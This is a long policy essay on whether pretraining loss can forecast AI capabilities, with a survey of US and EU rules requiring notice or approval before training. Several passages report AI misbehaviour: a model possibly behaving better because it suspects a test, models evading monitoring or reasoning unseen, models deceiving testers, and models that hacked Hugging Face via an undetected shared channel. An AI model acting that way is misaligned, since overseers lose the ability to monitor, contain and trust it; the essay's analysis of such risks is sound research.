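Loss can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. According to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a more confident model needs a matching gain in accuracy to score better on perplexity, but the more accurate model does not always score better. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 51%, so it gets every question right, and its loss is 0.67. Another gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine out of ten questions and 1% on the tenth. It gets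 10% of the questions wrong, but its loss is only 0.47.

### Six ways to forecast a test score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran the most systematic test of capability forecasts before the recent debate about loss. They took 38 models with known scores on six general benchmarks, covering skills such as mathematics, answering science questions and following instructions. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then forecast the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all earlier groups. They counted errors only for the frontier models in each group.

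All six methods started from either the computation used in training or the release date. Two of them fitted an S-shaped curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. The other four first forecast a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. One such measure was the Elo rating, borrowed from chess, that a model earns when people compare its answers with another model's. The other, PC-1, summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks in one number. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

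| Method | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 points is respectable, but a rule that applied to models predicted to score above 50% would often misclassify a model that actually scored between 42% and 58%. Each group also included few frontier models, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

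The two best methods started from a model's release date. The date reflects both growth in computation and better training techniques, which probably explains why these methods did so well. But a forecast based on the date describes the best model that anyone is likely to have by then, so two companies that applied for permits on the same day would get the same forecast. A regulator deciding on one company's training run needs to know how that run differs from the trend.

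Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how future AI agents would score, using release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict benchmark scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, they expected a score of 54% by January 2026 with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best available setup. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about 6 points too high. The lower forecast was roughly 20 points too low, judging by the 74% or so that the benchmark's maintainers got from the same model with their own very simple setup, which was not identical to the one in the forecast.

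The gap between the two forecasts is itself a problem, because a forecast made before training would have to anticipate what people will build around the model afterward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale's simple tools and 62.2% with the best public setup, though the model's weights were the same.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Companies had long treated their loss figures as trade secrets. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI had measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732, according to 机器之心.

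The case for the measure is that it reflects a wide range of abilities in one number and does not hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do. A developer can also take the measurement before reinforcement learning begins, which gives earlier warning than testing the finished model.

Pachocki's proposal appears in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a 2026 post by David Manheim. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

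That admission shows how much the forecast leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same complaint more bluntly, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### The trend that broke

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

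Suppose a regulator had used the old trend in February 2026 to forecast the loss of a model due nine months later:

old trend: 0.022 × 0.75 = 0.017

new trend: 0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117

The regulator would have expected a very small improvement but seen one that would have taken more than five years on the old trend. The same uncertainty affects Pachocki's danger zone. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or about a year and a half at the old one.

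The break does not contradict the scaling law. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham were outsiders studying a series of OpenAI models trained with different methods and amounts of computation. OpenAI could run small tests of each new method and may have known quite well what loss to expect. A license applicant would therefore have a much better forecast than the regulator, unless the applicant had to hand over the results of its small runs.

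Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the faster trend will last. A pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research. On this reading, the faster trend is partly a one-time catch-up.

Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year over the first three years and 0.043 a year since, so Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. An industry-wide breakthrough in pretraining would probably have produced a larger increase at Anthropic.

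The OpenAI data also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible.

Some capability trends have also sped up. METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months. That raises growth over a year from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through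 a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts allowed, showed a steady trend. The accuracy of a forecast about the same models could therefore depend on the test used.

### Nearly the same loss, very different models

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious for a pre-training permit is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

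Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different texts and units, so they cannot be compared with each other.)

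The two Claude models differ by 10.5 points at nearly the same loss, GPT-4o and o1 by 15.5, and GPT-4o and o3 by 22. Epoch estimates that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year. If Anthropic's version of the index rises at a similar rate, 22 points is about 16 months of progress that a forecast of loss would have missed. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

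*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets a lower bound on what it can do, but no upper bound. A company can use the lower bound to judge whether an expensive run will be worthwhile, but a regulator needs an upper bound to rule out a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

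The capability that developers can add at a fixed loss is partly predictable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that estimates a model's score on the index from its loss and release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same held for closed models, AI would still progress at about half speed under a cap on loss.

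Ivanov isn't sure it would. Companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else. The sample also begins after the first reasoning models appeared. GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart, and at 6.9 points a year they should have differed by about 6 points, but they differed by 22. The formula describes how capability grew once a new method was in use, and would not have predicted the method.

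### What happens when loss becomes a limit

The second drawback of Kaplan's approach is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They would give up almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. As 机器之心 reports, a company could change how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use test text in an unfamiliar format, and the finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Making a model look weaker on the capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

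*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to words that occur in the test, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that quickly, but would find it harder to judge a company that started training its models to predict several tokens at once, which might be a trick or a real improvement. The auditor would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it had hidden abilities.

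An AI developer could adjust its forecast of a model's loss to get a permit, much as a plant's owner can adjust its own emissions forecast to stay under an air permit's limit. With loss, however, the developer would have the same incentive before and after approval: to forecast a high loss, which suggests a less capable model, and then to measure a high one after training. Comparing the two would therefore not expose the manipulation, and the regulator would have to test the finished model.

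Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push companies toward smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic compared four models that had gone through later training together. On its automated audit, where lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, the models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 in order of increasing size. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models, and the largest may have behaved better because it was the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

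There is disagreement about which kind of progress is more dangerous. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Faisal reports that Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer can measure the first two only once a model exists, so they would be of little help in a decision made before training.

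Larsen and colleagues still support a cap on loss as a first standard that companies could improve later. But they think it quite possible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

### Comparing one company with another

Manheim objects that loss is an average per token, and Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to guess, so Anthropic's models look better by this measure than they would if both companies used the same tokens.

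Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.72. Under a rule that loss per token may not fall below 0.75, only the second company would have to stop.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* fixes this by multiplying each model's average by its number of tokens to recover the total, then adjusting the totals to a common token count. In the example, both models would come out at 0.90. Ivanov made this kind of correction for the open models, and OpenAI employees told Manheim that it would not be hard to do. Manheim replied that a company making a good-faith effort to reach a common rule should not leave it to others to explain how to make the rule fair.

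The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, which none of them had trained on. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble this text fairly easily. Ivanov found that losses on ordinary web pages, code and a mixture of other texts were strongly correlated, and that the choice of text barely changed the main result. The problem of comparison therefore looks solvable, but even a perfect common unit would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning.

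### Computation buys more each year

A regulator could forecast capabilities from the amount of computation instead of from loss, since a company has to plan that amount in advance. This forecast goes out of date as developers find better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months (an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year), with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year.

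At the lower rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. At the higher rate, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24. These estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so a regulator could not reliably correct for the decline by lowering a threshold on a fixed schedule.

Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心, suggesting that future frontier models might each take fewer than 10^26 operations, like most of the Claude models released in 2026, even at a developer that puts no limit on the pace of its research. Computation would still matter a great deal, but companies would use much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A forecast based on the total operations in one training run would miss most of that work.

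Larsen and colleagues warn that while a limit on loss is in force, companies would keep discovering improvements they could not use. If someone stole these improvements, or the limit were relaxed, the next model could be far better than the last, and the earlier trend would predict it poorly.

### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

These results apply to very different forecasts, and a permit system would have to say which one it relied on:

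| Forecast | How far ahead | Error so far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer predicts its own loss from small runs | Before the large run, across a 10,000-fold increase in computation | Small, if the training method stays the same |
| Outsiders extend a company's past losses | Months | Sevenfold in the rate of improvement during 2026 |
| Outsiders predict the best score on a known benchmark | About a year | Typically 8 to 20 points in past data; about 6 and 20 points in two forecasts for January 2026 |
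| Anyone infers overall capability from loss | Once the loss is known or forecast | Up to 22 index points, more than a year's progress |
| Anyone predicts a particular new dangerous ability | No method has a good record | Unknown |

Most of the large forecasting errors underestimated capabilities. Loss fell faster than the trend, reinforcement learning added more than expected from loss, and models with simple tools did better than the cautious forecast. The exception was the optimistic forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, which was slightly too high. A regulator that had relied on these forecasts to decide which models were safe to train would have wrongly cleared more models than it wrongly blocked.

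Prediction errors also grow when a company changes its methods, which is when a regulator would most need a forecast. A developer could probably predict the capabilities of a slightly larger version of an existing model, trained in the same way, fairly well from small training runs and the older model's test results. But in 2023 nobody could have used GPT-4's loss to predict o3's capabilities, because the training method that made o3 so much stronger was not yet part of the training plan.

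## What do AI laws and proposals require before training starts?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get permission to train an AI model. The EU requires notice of large training runs, and some US states require companies to publish general safety plans. Several proposals would require more, and a few would give legal weight to forecasts of a model's capabilities.

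The table lists the main laws and proposals, from the weakest to the strongest in what they demand before training:

| Law or proposal | What the developer must forecast | Can training start without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Nothing about a particular run | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Total computation | Yes, with notice to the European Commission |
| California's SB 1047, early text (2024) | That the model will lack hazardous capabilities, if the developer wants an exemption | Yes |
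| Outline by Anthropic's chief executive (2026) | The risks of the new model | Yes, unless the government blocks it |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill (2024) | Capabilities, and how they will develop during training | No, for high-concern systems |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | That the model will not be superintelligent | No |

### State laws and safety plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a company once it has started training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. A covered company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. The framework must cover how the company reviews those risks when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but it need not cover the decision to train. If the company voluntarily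 adds a commitment about training to its framework, it could be fined for breaking it.

New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. A company would have had to write and publish a safety protocol before training its first model large enough to bring it under the law. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

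*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are now substantially identical. Illinois also requires outside audits. Bullock supports these laws but describes two weaknesses. A company can comply with California's law by publishing a document that covers every required topic but contains very little information, as xAI did. In Illinois, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient.

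### Federal bills that start at release

The best-developed federal proposal of 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would not regulate the start of training either. It is a discussion draft, dated June 2, by Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. According to Bullock, it would require companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the auditors and set minimum standards for their work. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but points out that it leaves unclear what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

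In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives and training the model. Lawyers disagree about how many existing state laws the override would cover. It would almost certainly cover a state permit for training runs, so during that time neither the states nor the federal government would have such a permit. Bullock thinks the override makes the draft, as written, worse than nothing.

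The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a stricter proposal on December 4, 2026. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The testing requirement would also cover models that a company uses only internally, but it would not prevent theft before the tests were finished.

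The government has already improvised a control at this stage. On June 12, 2026, it used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic got no due process, and the government relied on legal powers designed for other purposes.

### Notice to the European Commission

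The EU's AI Act requires developers to forecast mainly how much computation training will use. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training computation passes 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold for presumed systemic risk, or after learning that it will. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate this computation before a large pretraining run, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%.

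For pretraining, developers can use a common approximation:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If the developer later decided to use another 2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission would start running when the developer knew the model would cross the threshold.

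In its notice, a developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it can support this argument with forecast benchmark scores, including ones extrapolated from smaller models. This is a small prediction-based rule already in force. The developer has a reason to forecast low scores, because if the Commission accepts the argument, the developer avoids the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission accepts the argument by mistake, it can designate the model as a systemic risk later, but by then the model may have been in use for months without those safeguards.

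The notice does not delay training. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model on the EU market. The Act gives it no explicit power to stop a training run after receiving a notice.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show compliance, calls for more forecasting. A company that signs its safety chapter has to set risk tiers and estimate when it will build a model in a higher tier than any it has already built. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but has to explain its assumptions. It also promises to plan brief evaluations during training and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. The company judges this itself, although the EU's AI Office can see its reasoning.

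Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The estimates are still among the code's more useful features, because officials can compare the dates with what happens.

The United States also briefly had a notice requirement. The 2023 executive order required companies to report planned training runs above its threshold, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

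### SB 1047's exemption for models expected to be safe

California came closest to giving a developer's own forecast legal force. SB 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for changes people might make after training. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

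A developer could also make the determination by a simpler route if it expected the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already cleared, and to be no more capable in general. By either route, the developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. It could begin training without the office's agreement.

The certificate freed the developer from most of the bill's other duties. Without it, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol before training began. The developer also could not start training if an unreasonable risk of severe harm remained. After training, the developer could test the model and seek the exemption again.

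A developer might certify a model in good faith and then find that the finished model could help make a weapon. The bill would have treated that developer as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. This was fair to the developer, but it came too late for security, because the exemption would have removed the protection against theft during the weeks when the forecast could prove wrong.

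Many critics thought nobody could honestly make the determination. Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI, a research company, argued that a developer cannot ensure that a general-purpose model will never be misused, because other people decide how to use and modify it. Startup investors warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be perjury.

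The exemption, by then renamed a "limited duty exemption", was still in the bill when the state Senate passed it in May 2024. The Assembly removed the exemption that summer, probably in part because of the criticism. It had also become less necessary. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others with similar performance, which could have included many cheap and harmless models in later years. The Assembly limited the bill to models above the threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train, which left fewer harmless models to exempt.

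The final bill dropped the capability forecast but kept the precautions. Before training, every covered developer would have had to secure its model, prepare a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It would then have had to assess the model's dangers before using or releasing it. This was a better design, and it relied on the developer's conduct, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

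### Amodei's outline

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger role for government in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles for federal legislation are risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier.

Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Under his proposal, the government could also block training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined administrative process for this, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

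A company could therefore go ahead unless officials objected, much as a sponsor can begin a drug trial unless the FDA orders a hold. Kaplan describes OpenAI's common limits, by contrast, as commitments that each company would make for itself. The embedded evaluators may matter more than the power to block, because they would have roughly the same access as employees.

Amodei's waiting period would come after training. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. An agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

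*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

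Lifland, who works for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. In the same model, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These figures depend on many guesses about how AI research will speed up, but the underlying argument is sound, because a company whose researchers keep improving their methods while a run is postponed will start that run with better methods.

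The delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to put security in place before training produces the weights. Anthropic did not need to predict the model's exact capabilities to decide that its security was not ready.

The critics most worried about AI find the outline too weak. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to give the United States time to negotiate with China. He would rather limit the computation used for research than tie training to proof of adequate safeguards. He still supports the power to block training, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work, but he doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, though he agrees with Amodei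 that states should stay free to go further than a federal law.

### A permit scored on forecasting

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) contains the most detailed plan for a permit based on predicted capabilities. The center, a Washington research and advocacy group, published the draft bill in April 2024 for Congress to use as a model, under the name Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the act, a new federal agency would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern, at first using computation to separate the lowest two. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through the bill section by section.

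Medium-concern systems were at first defined as those trained with at least 10^24 operations. Their developers would not need a permit. Before training, a developer would have to register who was doing the work, where, for what purpose and with how much computation. It would also have to predict the model's final scores on benchmarks the agency chose. It would then have to test the model every month. If the model reached 80% on any of certain benchmarks, it would become a high-concern system, so the developer would have to stop and report it.

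Mowshowitz finds it strange to ask for scores before training. The rule makes more sense for deciding how closely to monitor a training run than for deciding whether to approve it. Given the typical errors that Pimpale and colleagues found, a developer that honestly registered a predicted score of 70% could easily end up with a model that scores 80%. The monthly tests would catch this, but a model can improve a great deal in a month.

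For a high-concern system, the developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. To get a training permit, it would submit:

1. The maximum capabilities it intended the system to have, and why they would be safe.
2. A theory predicting how the capabilities would develop during training.
3. A plan for noticing when results differed from the theory, telling the government and, if necessary, halting the run.
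4. A maximum budget of computation and a schedule.
5. Protections against intruders and against the model itself escaping.

The agency would score each application partly on the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". This would discourage vague or falsely modest forecasts, because they would give a developer a poor record. It would also favor established companies, since newcomers have no record.

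The bill also partly addresses later stages of training. A permit would cover a particular system, and a developer that wanted to add features not listed in its application would have to apply again. A company that thought of a new kind of reinforcement learning after pretraining might therefore need a second permit. Mowshowitz objects that "features" is unclear and could cover trivial changes.

Mowshowitz's larger worry is how much discretion the agency would have. A company could spend heavily on preparing a run without knowing what score would be enough. The agency could also consider the applicant's reputation, which a hostile administration might use to turn down a company it disliked. Mowshowitz would replace many of the scores with fixed requirements, though he calls the list of considerations a great start. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected the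 whole bill as an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a restriction that stops speech before it happens. His objection depends on whether courts would treat training a model as speech.

Congress did not take up the bill, and the Center for AI Policy later issued a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the proposal that would go furthest, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (H.R. 10538 in the House). It would make it illegal to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

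A bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to file a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

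The pause itself requires only an estimate of computation, not a forecast of capabilities. But it could last a long time, because officials can miss a deadline for new rules, as they did after the 2025 pause in pathogen research funding. A Congress or president that opposed the new department could also prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff.

The permanent ban does require a forecast, because a developer would have to know before training that its model would not meet the definition of superintelligence. A person who violated the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its legal existence. If a model turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction. Few other proposals specify as clearly what should happen to a model that proves more capable than expected.

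But the definition is a poor basis for a criminal penalty. Some models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, and experts could disagree about whether the next one would. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict reading might ban much of what companies now sell.

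Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Amodei opposes any general pause because, he argues, authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, but the pause in the United States would not depend on one.

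### Moving from notice to approval

A government could also tighten its rules in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2025 proposal to let only supervised developers train risky frontier systems, starts from the existing duties to report large training runs. It would next require risk assessments, and then approval before training, again for runs above a computation threshold. Data centers would report how customers used their chips, making it harder to train a large model in secret. Developers would also have to pass another check before release.

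The paper proposes eventually extending this system abroad through an international agency that would certify each country's regulation. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips. This would partly answer the complaint that strict rules at home help competitors elsewhere, but only if the countries that make the chips cooperate. According to the paper, such institutions would probably take years or decades to build.

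Requiring only notice at first would let officials test forecasts of capability before using them to decide whether a training run could start. If developers had to file these forecasts along with their estimates of computation, officials could compare several years of forecasts with the finished models and learn which developers forecast well and which kinds of capability nobody could predict. But AI may advance too quickly for a gradual approach, and a notice requirement needs a firm legal basis to last several years. In October 2024, the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to explicitly authorize the Commerce Department's reporting rule. Congress had not done so when Trump revoked the order behind the rule three months later.

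## Which licensing tools would work for AI training, and which would not?

Anyone drafting a law to require approval before AI training would probably borrow procedures from regulators who already issue licenses based on forecasts. Each procedure relies on some fact about reactors, drugs or power plants. For example, the NRC can grant a construction permit on a weak safety finding because the reactor holds no fuel during construction. Only some of these facts also hold for AI training.

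### How a training run differs from a building site

A reactor cannot melt down before it is fueled, but an AI model gains abilities throughout training, so it can become dangerous before the developer has finished it. The developer can lower the risk by keeping the unfinished model off the internet and monitoring it, but the monitoring can fail. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company detected this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face.

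Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied over the internet, and revoking the developer's license would not affect a stolen copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could download in a little over two hours. A developer therefore needs good security before the weights are worth stealing.

Training is also much faster than construction. TerraPower waited two years for its Kemmerer permit, while a pretraining run can finish in ten weeks. But pausing a run costs little, because the developer can save a checkpoint, use the chips for other work and resume weeks later. A half-built reactor has no other use, and its owner pays interest while it stands idle. Justice Douglas's worry about sunk costs is therefore weaker for a pause in training than for a reactor, although it becomes serious again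 once the developer has a finished model that it cannot sell.

Developers use small models to predict what large ones will do, much as drug companies use animals to predict how people will respond to a drug. In both cases a formula converts the result, and nobody knows the size of the error in advance. Monkeys tolerated TGN1412, but the cells relevant to its effect in people lacked the drug's target in monkeys. A small model can likewise lack a skill entirely, which leaves the developer nothing to extrapolate from. AI developers have the advantage that they can train a series of models, each slightly larger than the last, whereas toxicologists have no comparable series of animals between monkeys and people. The series is less helpful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning on long tasks, because small models may succeed too rarely to learn much.

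### The conditions for approval regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether AI meets the conditions that make drug approval possible. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company can go on to the next stage. The testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Companies follow the regulator's rules for tests because they need its approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because its standards are higher than their own. A drug company also expects to need approval for future drugs, so it has a reason to keep the regulator's trust even when its current products sell well.

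Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that support this system for drugs:

1. The regulator can identify the product, such as a particular molecule.
2. It can identify the companies that develop the product.
3. Tests can detect and measure the main risks.
4. The regulator can see whether a company has done the tests.
5. Companies cannot easily develop or sell the product in secret.
6. The industry has few enough companies to oversee, and doctors, insurers and other institutions help enforce the rules.

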